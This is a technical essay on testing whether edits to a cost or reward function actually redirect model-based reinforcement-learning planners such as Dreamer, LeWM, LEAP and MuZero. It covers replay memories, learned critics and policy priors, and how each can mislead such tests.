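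Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted with this design, and faster than with local forgetting. They also passed two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one in which the zone around T1 also became slippery. The design suits these tasks especially well because their rewards fall into a few groups. Of the LoCA experiments, this one comes closest to editing a cost module, because almost nothing but the reward estimate at T1 changes before the agent updates its values, although the agent still has to learn the new reward from experience.

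Alver and colleagues' paper appears to be the latest to report LoCA results. Work from 2026 has returned to the problem of stale memories with DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, but after changes in how the world works, not changes in reward. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that shows when old data is worth keeping. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity from n_o old observations and n_f fresh ones, all with noise of variance σ², and the old ones are off by M. The error is smallest if the old data get the weight

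β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

and the fresh data get the rest. The formula also fits the reward estimates in a LoCA test. At T1 the reward has changed by M = 3. With 100 old observations, 10 fresh ones and σ² = 0.5, the old data should get a weight of about 0.006, which is almost nothing. At T2 nothing has changed, so M = 0, and there are no fresh observations, so the weight approaches 1. One rule for the whole memory, based on age alone, can't be right for both places.

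Yang and colleagues used a simulated walking robot to test a rule that keeps only the newest 10,000 samples. When the robot's motors permanently lost half their strength, the rule raised the average return from 177 to 323. When the loss came and went, the rule lowered the return from 481 to 290. A memory that kept a more varied selection of past experience matched or beat both alternatives in each case, with returns of 387 and 484. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that drops old samples when its prediction errors indicate a shift.

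### Locating the failure with a direct edit

All the LoCA experiments change the environment's reward, and the agent has to learn about the change from experience. It must correct its reward estimate and then use the corrected estimate to change its policy. A poor return in Phase 2 could come from a failure at either step. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the intrinsic cost is built in, so an edit to it takes effect without any learning. Van Seijen and colleagues mention existing agents that also have this property, a family of planners called PETS, which learn how the world works but receive the true reward function from their designers.

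An agent's policy can fail even when its reward estimates are still good. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained a DreamerV3 agent on four small grid tasks in a row, with all its experience kept in memory. By the end, the agent's average return on one of the earlier tasks was between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, below Nijjer's pass mark of 0.6. Yet its reward predictions for that task separated success from ordinary steps as well as they had right after it learned the task, and its critic still gave high values to the right states.

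Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined experience. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement-learning update did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, but training the policy to copy its best imagined attempts restored it in all three. The world model therefore still contained enough information to teach the task, but the usual update failed to use it to restore the skill. The experiment had only three runs on small grid tasks, and the tasks changed while their rewards did not, so it shows only that such a failure is possible.

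An experimenter could find out which step failed by combining the LoCA test with a direct edit:

1. Train an agent on task A and make two identical copies.
2. Put one copy through Phase 2. Then read its reward estimates for T1 and T2, which should be 1 and 2.
3. In the other copy, skip Phase 2 and override the reward model so that it returns 1 at T1. Freeze all learning and test the agent from everywhere.
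4. If this copy still heads for T1, let its value function learn from the edited reward and test again. Then do the same with its policy.

The comparison would work as follows for an agent that had failed the LoCA test:

| Reward estimates after Phase 2 | Choices after the direct edit | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Learning the new reward |
| Correct | Wrong | Turning the reward estimate into choices |
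| Wrong | Wrong | Both |
| Correct | Correct | Other damage in Phase 2, such as forgetting how to get to T2 |

A direct edit also solves the replay buffer problem, because the experimenter can recalculate the stored rewards, as with the costs in the robot's memory. No outdated rewards remain at T1, and she doesn't have to delete anything from T2.

Step 3 would probably separate two agents that both pass the LoCA test. PlaNet searches for a new plan whenever it acts, so it should respond to the edited reward even with all learning frozen. Dreamer acts from a trained policy, which the edit does not change. With local forgetting, DreamerV2 adapts because it retrains that policy on imagined experience during Phase 2. Its success shows that the reward still affects what the agent learns, and that the world model extends this effect to places the agent has not revisited. It does not show that the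 reward affects each choice as the agent makes it.

An agent could also pass the test without search or planning. If it had stored its distance from every state to T1 and to T2, it could use those distances to switch correctly, like the robot with stored counts of steps and wet patches.

### Devaluation for language-model agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for agents in which a language model chooses the actions. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior in people: a weak grasp of which action leads to which outcome, and habits that are too strong.

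In this design, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback, as in the rat experiments. To make the outcome worthless, the experimenter can either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worth nothing.

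If the reward drops to zero without the agent being told, the agent has to learn this from experience, as in Phase 2 of the LoCA test. A language model often never sees its reward, which is a score that the training procedure uses to adjust the model's weights. If the weights are frozen and the input doesn't mention the reward, the agent would have no information about the change. An agent that can learn in this phase may still keep making the trained response afterward, either because it didn't learn about the change or because it learned about it but didn't use the information. The agent also has to experience the new outcome without making the trained response. If it makes the response and earns nothing, training may weaken the response directly, much as a disgusting pellet would punish a rat for pressing the lever.

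Telling the agent that an outcome is now worthless removes the need to discover the change. This tests whether the agent understands the statement and applies it to a response it learned from rewards. But a language model has been trained on many texts about how people treat worthless things, so it might stop responding because that is the likely continuation, without using any value it had attached to the outcome. Telling the agent changes only its input, so it is not equivalent to a direct edit either.

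Schulz and Scheuber illustrate why the route matters with an experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps. Some participants received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted fearfully when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

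To check whether a result could come from reading alone, Schulz and Scheuber would ask language models from other developers to predict it. If those models predict that the agent will stop, its stopping could reflect either a changed value or just a plausible continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber would also give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training history and see whether it behaves the same way. Their most informative test would silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response, while leaving the input unchanged. If strong habits had made the agent insensitive to the outcome's value, it should become sensitive again. This test requires an agent with separable parts for habits and goal-directed choices, which they concede current architectures rarely have.

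Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment, and nobody else appears to have published results from either version.

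## Does a new cost redirect planners that use learned world models?

Some working planners follow LeCun's design closely enough that an experimenter can replace the cost and change nothing else. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) did this in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* with a simulated ball in two rooms, and the ball reached its goal in 49 of 50 trials, up from 27. Most other results are harder to interpret because researchers often changed the cost together with the search or the world model, or recorded only whether the agent reached its goal. An agent can miss its goal even when it chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

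### Planning toward a picture

Many of these planners take their goal state from a picture that the user supplies. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a 2026 system whose developers include LeCun, works this way. With the settings that Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, used for it, one cycle runs as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the camera image into a list of 192 numbers called a latent representation. It turns the goal image into another such list, z_g.
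2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 steps long.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the representation ẑ of the final state, advancing five steps at a time.
4. The cost of the sequence is the squared distance J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².
5. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, calculates the mean and spread of their actions, and draws 300 new sequences from that range. It does this 10 times, or 30 times on the hardest search.
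6. The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

This process of drawing, selecting and redrawing plans is called the cross-entropy method. It needs only a cost for each candidate, not slopes, but it can stop short of the best plan. Suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to drive, and the first batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the goal is far to the right, the best tenth of the batch has a mean of about 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The next round moves the mean to 2.48 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.17. The mean then levels off at about 2.98 because the spread has nearly vanished. If an engineer moved the goal from 2, which this planner can reach, to 4, the planner would stop about 1 short even though it was following the new cost. A wider first batch or a minimum spread would fix this.

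Changing the goal image replaces z_g and so changes the cost of every state without retraining, which makes it a ready-made cost swap. Two other such planners, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, also compare predicted representations with that of a goal image. Zeng and colleagues quote success rates for DINO-WM that LeWM's developers measured: 100% at moving between two rooms (TwoRooms), 86% at moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube), 79% at positioning a two-part arm (Reacher) and 74% at pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T).

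Success rates like these are weak evidence that the goal image directs the agent, even though they combine trials with many different goals. In the LeWM trials, the start changes along with the goal, and the goal image shows the scene 25 steps later in the same recording. Some goals therefore require almost no action. When Zeng and colleagues sorted the Cube trials by how far the cube had to move, LeWM solved the trials that required almost no movement but only 27% of the quarter that required the most. If the cube starts in place, the trial can count as a success even if the goal image had no effect on the planner. A better test would keep the start fixed and give the planner two goals that require different movements.

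### Replacing the cost and nothing else

Two similar images can show states that are far apart. In Mylonas and Spyropoulos's DotWall task, a wall with one doorway separates two rooms. When the ball is just across the wall from its goal, the image looks much like the goal image, but the ball has to go around through the doorway. A planner that predicts only a few steps may not look far enough ahead for the detour to lower the cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested raw image distance on pairs of positions in the room without the goal, using layouts reserved for evaluation. It gave the position with the shorter trip a lower cost in 48.5% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

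They added a small network, the adapter, that transforms the predicted and goal representations before the planner computes the distance between them. To train it, they first let the planner make trips that started near the goal, where the raw distance worked well. The adapter learned to assign a lower cost to images from later in a successful trip than to earlier ones. They then moved the starting points farther and farther from the goal. The encoder and the world model stayed frozen and never received the adapter's output, so the adapter could affect behavior only through the cost.

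The comparison used the same starts, goals, search settings and random seeds for both costs. The adapter had not trained on these goals. PointMaze is a second task, in which a ball moves through a U-shaped corridor.

| Trials | Raw image distance | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
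| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

In DotWall, the new cost turned 22 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If each changed outcome had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this result would be about one in four million. Only the cost differed, so the new cost caused the improvement.

The result shows less about whether the planner found the lowest-cost plan under either cost. In one trial with the raw distance, the ball stayed in its starting room until time ran out. Staying there may have been the right choice under that cost, but it counts as a failure in the success rate. Changing the cost so that the ball should go somewhere useless would test equally well whether the planner follows its cost, but someone trying to improve a planner has no reason to make that change.

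*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* addresses misleading distances differently, by training the encoder itself so that the distance between two representations approximates the cost of traveling from one state to the other. The best version, whose distance can depend on the direction of travel, succeeded in 71% of trials on a wall task with small movements, 96% with larger movements, and 63% in mazes with new layouts. The better of two encoders with ordinary training reached 55%, 89% and 54%. But a new encoder changes both the cost and the representations that the world model predicts, so these gains can't be attributed to the cost alone.

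A planner can also use more than one cost with the same trained model. In *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) train a LeWM-type model together with a function d that estimates how many steps separate a state from the goal. The planner can minimize either d or the ordinary distance between representations. On recordings of Push-T, d had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps, compared with 0.65 for LeWM's distance. Bai and Xiong nevertheless plan with the ordinary distance on Push-T and Cube, where contact between objects matters most. With that distance, their model beat LeWM by 14.2 percentage points on Cube. Both models used the same cost formula, so the gain came from the training. The planner can also blend the two costs as (1 − α)d + αℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary distance. An engineer could therefore raise α without changing the model and calculate beforehand at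 what value the preferred plan should change.

### Adding a second term

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, present a planner called LEAP, which keeps LeWM's encoder and world model but minimizes

J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖² + 10E

Another network estimates physical quantities from the last two predicted representations, and E is the average squared difference between these estimates and the true values at the goal. LEAP also replaces the cross-entropy method with a search that follows the slope of the cost. This search starts from the output of a proposal network, which was trained on recorded expert actions and takes the goal as an input.

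LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials across four tasks, compared with 77.5% for LeWM with the cross-entropy method. Pham and Bera caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of each component. In a separate experiment with 50 trials per task, they removed one cost term at a time and kept the proposal network, the search and the starts the same. The table gives success rates in percent:

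| Cost | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRooms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Image distance only | 90 | 94 | 86 | 94 | 91.0 |
| E only | 34 | 56 | 22 | 96 | 52.0 |

LeWM with the cross-entropy method scored 77.0% in trials of this size. LEAP scored 19.5 points higher, and 14 of those points remained without the second term, E. The other 5.5 points amount to 11 trials out of 200, and Pham and Bera had chosen E's weight of 10 because it did best in 50-trial comparisons like this one. With a weight of 1 or 3, the mean fell to about 89%, below the result without E. Removing the image distance had a much larger effect, so the evidence that LEAP depends on that term is stronger.

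They also ran something closer to a cost-perturbation test, comparing the first plans that LEAP chose with and without the second term. As with the puddle penalty, raising the weight on a term should never increase that term's value in the best plan. With the weight at 10 instead of 0, LEAP chose a plan with a lower predicted physical error on 89% of starts, ranging from 73% in TwoRooms to 98% in Cube. On the other 11%, apart from ties, the search probably missed the lowest-cost plan under at least one of the two costs. This measure depends only on what the agent planned, so a wrong prediction about the world can't distort it.

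### A reward the agent never trained on

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, made a more drastic edit. Their agent is a modified DreamerV3 that estimates a few readable facts from its internal representation z, such as its own coordinates. A hand-written function r converts these facts into a reward. The predicted reward is

R(z) = Σ p(s | z) r(s)

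where p(s | z) is the estimated probability that the facts are s, and the sum runs over all possibilities. To give the agent a new task, the experimenter replaces r.

In two of the environments, a flat grid and a 3D world, each with four rooms, the agents trained to reach the center of the top-right room. Tamassia and colleagues then moved the reward to the bottom-left room. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, they changed where the boxes should go. With no further training, the agent planned in its learned model using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly expands the promising ones. The agent could add up to 256 nodes to the tree before each move.

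Agents trained with full labels for the facts completed the new tasks in 75.6% of episodes. The same search with a perfect simulator completed 79.3%, so most failures probably came from the limited search and not from errors in the learned model. In the larger 3D world, no agent reached the farthest goal. On the easy and medium grid problems, the fully labeled agents reached the new goal every time by the shortest possible route, though each problem had only nine episodes. These successes are informative because an engineer could have calculated that route from the new reward alone, while a policy left over from training would have headed for the opposite corner.

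The edit works only if the facts include the information used to compute the new reward, which was missing for the robot whose predicted states left out carpet. The facts also have to be correct. If the agent mistakes one room for another, the reward will appear in the wrong place, and a planner that follows the reward will go there. Agents that had received labels for only some locations succeeded less often, in 69.6% of episodes.

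Tamassia and colleagues also trained new policies on imagined experience with the new reward. The fully labeled agents adapted almost immediately. Like Dreamer's success in the LoCA test, this shows only that the reward affects learning.

### When the plan is cheap and the result is not

After a failed trial, an engineer needs to know whether the planner ignored its cost or followed it to a bad result. Zeng and colleagues investigated this in three failed Cube trials with LeWM. In two of them, they restored the simulator to the moment of the decision and carried out a different plan that the search had considered but not used. This gave them two costs for a plan, both measured as distances from the goal. The predicted cost uses the representation that the world model predicted, and the realized cost uses the encoding of the image that the plan produced.

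In one trial the two costs disagreed about which plan was better:

| | Original plan | Alternative plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 2.87 | 55.00 |
| Realized cost | 227.16 | 81.32 |
| Result | failure | success |

The planner correctly chose the plan with the lower predicted cost. The error was in the world model, whose prediction for that plan was too low by a factor of about 79. Someone who looked only at the cube's final position might have concluded that the goal image had no influence.

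In another trial, perfect predictions would still have led the planner to choose the original plan, which failed, because its realized cost was 207.37, compared with 345.24 for the successful alternative. The original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the alternative brought it within 1.49 cm, inside the 4 cm needed for success.

The third trial failed after Zeng and colleagues changed the colors or brightness of the images. It succeeded when they restored the original appearance of the current and goal images for only the first planning step. The robot, cube and goal were in the same positions in both cases. This encoder may represent a recolored picture of the same goal as a different goal, so an engineer who wants to use recoloring as a null edit has to encode both pictures and compare the resulting costs first.

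Zeng and colleagues picked these trials from among the failures, so the trials show that such errors occur but not how often. They also concede that the cases don't identify a single cause inside the model. The cross-entropy method acts on the average of its best group, not on one listed candidate, so the alternative plan only approximates what another search might have done. A broader check suggests that the encoder's errors are common. When Zeng and colleagues compared physically near and far states on Cube, LeWM placed the far state at least as close as the near one 45.5% of the time. This check used a normalized distance, not the planner's exact cost. PhyLatent, their own training method, reduced that rate to 32.8% and raised success on Cube from 69.7% to 81.7%.

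In a cost-perturbation test, the planner should therefore be judged by predicted cost. Realized cost tests the world model, and the cube's distance from its goal in centimeters tests whether the cost measures what its designers intended.

### Keeping the cost and changing the predictions

An experimenter can also leave the cost alone and edit the world model. The engineer could use this method to expose the robot that only multiplies stored counts by the current charges. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with agents that have no goal image. A network called the reward head scores each predicted state, and the planner looks for the actions with the highest total score. After training, the researchers changed how actions worked, for example by rotating the direction of every movement or delaying its effect. They froze the encoder and the reward head and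 let only the world model's predictor learn from what happened next.

The tests covered eight such changes, two in each of four tasks. With a frozen predictor, the agents had an average task score of 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a learning predictor, the score averaged 0.571 over 500 episodes and peaked at 0.678, and performance improved under all eight changes. The error in predicted representations fell by 83% on average. In examples from each task, the plan that did worse in the changed environment ranked higher with the old predictor and lower with the updated one. The reward head was the same both times, so the new predictions must have reversed the ranking.

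Only the predictor learned, so the improvement shows that these agents use its predictions to choose actions. It doesn't show that they would respond to a new reward, because the reward never changed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos showed that the cost influences behavior, but in a different system with a frozen predictor. A fuller test would make both changes, to the cost and to the predictor, in the same agent. It would also make the predictions worse in a known way, to see whether the planner makes the corresponding mistake.

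### What a causal test would add

These researchers wanted agents that succeed more often, and success rates are a suitable measure of that. None of them set out to test whether the cost causes the behavior. That test would require further controls, most of which need few new tools.

Null edits are especially easy with the cross-entropy method because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. Multiplying every total cost by 10 should give exactly the same plan if the random numbers are the same. Zhang and colleagues already multiply the reward by 10 on Push-T, and note that this doesn't affect the ranking. The value-guided planner uses MPPI, which averages all the candidates and gives more weight to those with lower costs. A null edit would also have to rescale the temperature that sets those weights, as with the Boltzmann-rational planner.

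The experimenters would also need to fix their predictions in advance. Before showing the agent a new goal, they could run the search offline with the new cost, record the first few actions it returns, and then compare these with what the agent does. Matching actions would count as evidence even if the cube ended up in the wrong place, but a lucky success with different actions would not.

The last control concerns where the search starts. Zhang and colleagues' planner starts each search with random actions centered on zero, which carry no information about any earlier goal. LEAP starts with a sequence from its proposal network, and on Cube it refines only that sequence. Because each goal comes from 25 steps later in the same recording, a network that predicted the demonstrator's next actions could bring the agent close to the goal without using the goal image. Goals from other recordings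 would remove this advantage.

Pham and Bera could also retrain the proposal network without the old goal, or give the two parts of LEAP conflicting goals. If the proposal network received goal A while the cost measured the distance to goal B, an agent controlled by its cost should go to B, as long as the search can reach B from its starting point. An agent that went to A would be following the proposal.

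## When do stored policies and value estimates mislead the test?

A learned policy or critic can make a robot fail a cost-perturbation test even though its planner works, or pass the test even though the robot doesn't search for a plan.

### When the route stays the same

The stored-policy robot takes the long route at every value of w, so it fails the test. This is the correct result if the claim being tested is that the cost drives the robot now. But the cost still explains the route, because it shaped the policy's training. An engineer who forgot this might look for an unlisted reason to avoid the short corridor, when there is none.

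A robot with LeCun's full design has both a policy and a planner, so it could fail the test at one fork and pass it at the next. Suppose the configurator uses the policy in places where the robot has made many trips and the planner everywhere else. After the engineer sets w to 0, the robot still takes the long route to its usual dock but drives through puddles in a new building. Both results are valid, but each applies only to the mode that was running, so she has to log the mode on every trip.

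The short-horizon planner's failure is more misleading because this robot does choose the route with the lowest total it can compute. With w = 0, the frozen critic keeps the totals at 9 for the short route and 7 for the other, so the robot doesn't switch. Retraining the critic lowers its estimate for the rest of the short route from 7 to 2, and the robot then switches to that route.

The robot switches to the short route before the critic has finished learning. The short route's total falls below 7 once the critic's estimate for the rest of that route falls below 5. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, the estimate after n updates is 2 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ. After four updates the estimate is 5.28, so the robot still takes the long route. The fifth update lowers it to 4.95, and the robot switches. An engineer who tested after the fourth update would record a failure, so she should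 check the critic's output instead of guessing how long to wait.

The robot's own driving may never supply those updates. As long as the critic overestimates the cost of the short route, the robot avoids it and collects no evidence that the charge is gone. An underestimate is easier to correct. Suppose the engineer instead keeps w at 5 and adds a charge of 6 for noise near the end of the long route, beyond the two steps that the robot predicts. The robot at first takes the long route and meets the noise, which raises the critic's estimate from 5 toward 11. Once the estimate passes 7, the robot switches to the short route. The critic has to learn from rescored memories or imagined trips to correct an overestimate as well.

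Planning can delay even the easier correction. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compares a planner with an agent that simply follows its value estimates. When the estimate for a state is too high, that agent goes straight there and discovers the error, whereas the planner may take longer to correct it. The paper also warns that value estimates can be badly wrong for actions that the stored policy would take but the planner would not, because the planner collects the training data.

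### When the route changes without a search

The weight-reading policy learned from planners with values of w from 0 to 10. It switches routes at w = 3, as they do, so it would pass a test that only varied w within that range. Adding a new kind of charge reveals the difference, as the charge on carpet did. With w at 5 and a noise charge of 6 on the long route, the short route totals 9 and the long route 13, so a full planner switches to the short route, but the policy stays on the long one. The proposal network in LEAP, which takes the goal as an input, is a policy of the same general kind.

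One can argue that the cost drives this robot when it responds to w. The current value of w changes the route in the right direction and at the right threshold. Someone who wants to keep the robot out of puddles can raise w and get the same result as with a planner. The planner has limits too, since it can't respond to a penalty on carpet if its predicted states leave out carpet. On this view, the policy is in effect a planner that did all its searching in advance.

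The argument on the other side is that w controls the route without going through the cost module, because the policy receives w directly and never receives the module's output. Suppose the engineer leaves w at 5 but overrides the module's output so that a wet state costs 1, like any other step. The full planner gets totals of 4 and 7 and switches routes. The weight-reading policy still receives w = 5 and stays on the long route. The module's scores normally agree with this policy's route because both depend on w, much as the factory's choice of w made cost and behavior match across the fleet of stored-policy robots.

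The policy also lacks the flexibility that LeCun wanted from an objective. It learned only from planners with a w of 10 or less, which all drove through the water at forks where the dry route was 12 steps longer than the wet one. The policy therefore learned to do the same regardless of w. A planner with w = 15 would take the detour, but the policy probably would not.

Both sides would predict the same behavior from each robot, but they disagree about what "driven by the cost" should mean. The engineer can avoid the dispute by making a narrower claim. Correct switches at many values of w are good evidence that w controls the route, but weak evidence that the robot searches for whatever the cost module scores lowest. To test that second claim, she should override the module's output or add a new cost.

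### How an old policy steers a search

Many agents use a learned policy to guide their search, so an edit may redirect them only partly. MuZero is the best-studied example. Its network assigns every action a in state s a probability P(s, a), called the prior, before the search begins. The search then runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one moves down a tree of predicted states, and in every state it takes the action with the highest value of

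Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × (c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for it. Q(s, a) is the average return the simulations have found after action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with higher values better. N(s, a) is the number of times they have tried a, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all actions. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the last factor stays close to 1.25 for a search of a few hundred simulations. After the search, the agent picks an action according to how often the simulations tried each one.

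A new reward can change Q, but P still contains the old preference. Suppose an agent at the fork has a prior of 0.98 for the long route and 0.02 for the short one. An engineer then removes the wet-patch charge, so that a full search would give the short route a Q of 0.7 and the long route 0.5. Until the search has tried the short route, its Q counts as 0. The search first tries the short route only when that route's second term exceeds the long route's whole score, which takes about 480 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues used between 10 and 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. With any of those budgets, this agent would choose the long route without ever trying the short one in its search. The example leaves out the random noise that MuZero adds to the prior at the start of the search, which can make the search try an unlikely action sooner.

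Suppose now that the search somehow knows both values from the start. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* analyzes this case. The 2020 paper proves that the share of trials an action receives approaches

share of a = λP(s, a) / (α − Q(s, a)), where λ = c√N / (A + N)

Here N is the number of simulations, A is the number of possible actions, c is a constant, and α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. The shares strike a compromise between a high Q and staying close to the prior, and λ is the weight on the prior. It falls roughly as 1/√N. With c = 1.25, the short route's share at the fork would be:

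| Simulations | Weight on the prior (λ) | Share with a prior of 0.02 | Share with a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 5% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 23% | 73% |
| 140 | 0.10 | 50% | 80% |
| 400 | 0.06 | 70% | 87% |

An agent that took the action with the most trials would therefore switch at about 140 simulations. In a real search the switch may come later, because a discovery deep in the tree can take many more simulations to affect the counts. For small simulation budgets, the paper recommends acting on the formula's exact solution instead of the counts. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses the same solution.

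Letting the policy learn after the edit may not help. As *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains, the network trains to imitate the search results, which sharpens its prior for later searches. If the search never tries the short route, those results contain only the old choice, and training strengthens the preference that caused the problem.

An outdated critic also affects this kind of search. MuZero adds up the predicted rewards along each path in the tree, then adds its value estimate for the last state. Editing the reward changes Q only through the steps inside the tree, because the value estimate still reflects the old reward, as it does in the short-horizon planner.

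### What MuZero does without its search

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much of MuZero's performance remains when the policy is used without search. They trained agents with search on eight tasks, then drew actions directly from the policy prior at test time. On their scale, an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

| Task | Score without search at test time |
|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | 32.6 |
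| Go on a 9-by-9 board | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (run) | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 |
| Hero | 100.3 |

The median was 90.3. Search mattered more during training than afterward. Agents that looked only one step ahead when computing what to learn and did not search when acting had a median of 46.7. In a separate evaluation of finished agents, which left out Go, search added 7.4 percentage points.

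None of these experiments changed the reward, so they show how far the policy could replace the search, not whether the agents would respond to a new reward. In Hero, it was impossible to tell from the scores whether the search was running. Changing the reward there might change the full agent's behavior but not the policy's, or the prior might keep both behaving as before. In Acrobot and Go, the search clearly changed what the agent did, so an edited reward is more likely to affect its choices too.

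The agents did not improve overall when given more search than they had trained with. At 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget, perhaps because errors in the learned model accumulated. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries the actions in an arbitrary order and takes the one with the highest value. Scores collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model and the value function was the only learned part the search used. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function was unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took.

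He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a similar weakness in MuZero's learned model, which tended to predict rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from a sample of states, they compared predicted and real rewards for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games.

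They then let the agents search with the usual prior or with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. To test the model on its own, they replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations of up to 16, 128 and 32 steps in the three games. With a uniform prior, the search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than the same search with a perfect simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the usual prior and enough simulations, planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions for which the model is accurate.

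This makes a failed cost edit harder to interpret. A new cost often makes an action the agent used to reject the best one, and the model and value function have had the least training on such actions. The search may consider the short route, predict its outcome badly and reject it, even though it is following the new cost. If the engineer stops the prior from guiding the search, she removes the old preference but also exposes the planner to these errors.

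But wrong predictions do not always harm the result. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found invalid states in MuZero's search trees for the board game Gomoku, including positions after the game had ended. The share of these positions grew as the end of the game approached and as the search got larger, but MuZero maintained its performance.

How well a policy performs without search also varies among newer planners. Spieler and Behnke (2026), who worked with TD-MPC2 in *Dream-MPC*, describe the gap between its policy and its planner as "quite large". TD-MPC2 is a planner for continuous control with a learned reward model, a value estimate for the end of each plan, and a policy that suggests where to start searching. A related system, BMPC, trains the policy to imitate the planner and gets a better policy. MuZero's high scores without search in 2020 are therefore weak evidence about planners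 with a different kind of policy.

Spieler and Behnke's own planner, Dream-MPC, takes five three-step plans from the policy and improves each with one gradient step on the predicted return. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model at each step, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's usual search. Dream-MPC performs well when the policy is already good, but after a change of cost it could adjust the old policy's plans only slightly. At the fork, it would probably refine the long route and never switch to the short one.

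Two other features of Dream-MPC would complicate a test. It starts optimizing each action from a mixture of the policy's suggestion and the action it optimized in the previous cycle, so a plan from before the edit can influence the first plans after it. An engineer would need to clear the stored plan when she makes the edit. The planner also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which grows as the estimates from several value networks diverge. This penalty might make the agent reject a route it has rarely taken, so the engineer has to include the penalty when she calculates the best plan.

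### Telling the robots apart

Each of four robots produces a different pattern of results when we make two edits and repeat one of them after retraining the critic. The noise charge of 6 is again near the end of the long route, and w is 5.

| Robot | w = 0, critic frozen | w = 0, critic retrained | Noise charge, critic retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | short | short | short |
| Stored policy | long | long | long |
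| Weight-reading policy | short | short | long |
| Short-horizon planner | long | short | short |

The table assumes that only the critic learns. The filtered planner would give the same results as the stored policy because it never receives a wet route to score. To tell them apart, the engineer could build a fork with two dry routes and add a charge to the shorter one.

Retraining the critic can change behavior even if the cost stays the same. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) tests a robot controller by removing its three modifications one at a time, including a new target for training the critic. On a balancing task, going back to the old target cut the average score from 387 to 186. On a hurdle task, the same change raised the average to 530, above the full system's. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 275 around the averages of 387 and 530, so neither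 effect is certain. To check for this kind of effect, the engineer should retrain the critic of an identical robot for the same length of time with the original cost. If that robot also changes its route, she can't attribute the change to her edit of the cost.

Resetting the critic without retraining it would be useless here. The critic would output 0 for both routes, so the short-horizon planner would get a total of 2 for each, and its choice between them would be uninformative. She could instead turn the critic off and extend the planner's predictions to seven steps. The planner would then compute totals of 4 and 7, provided its world model is accurate that far ahead.

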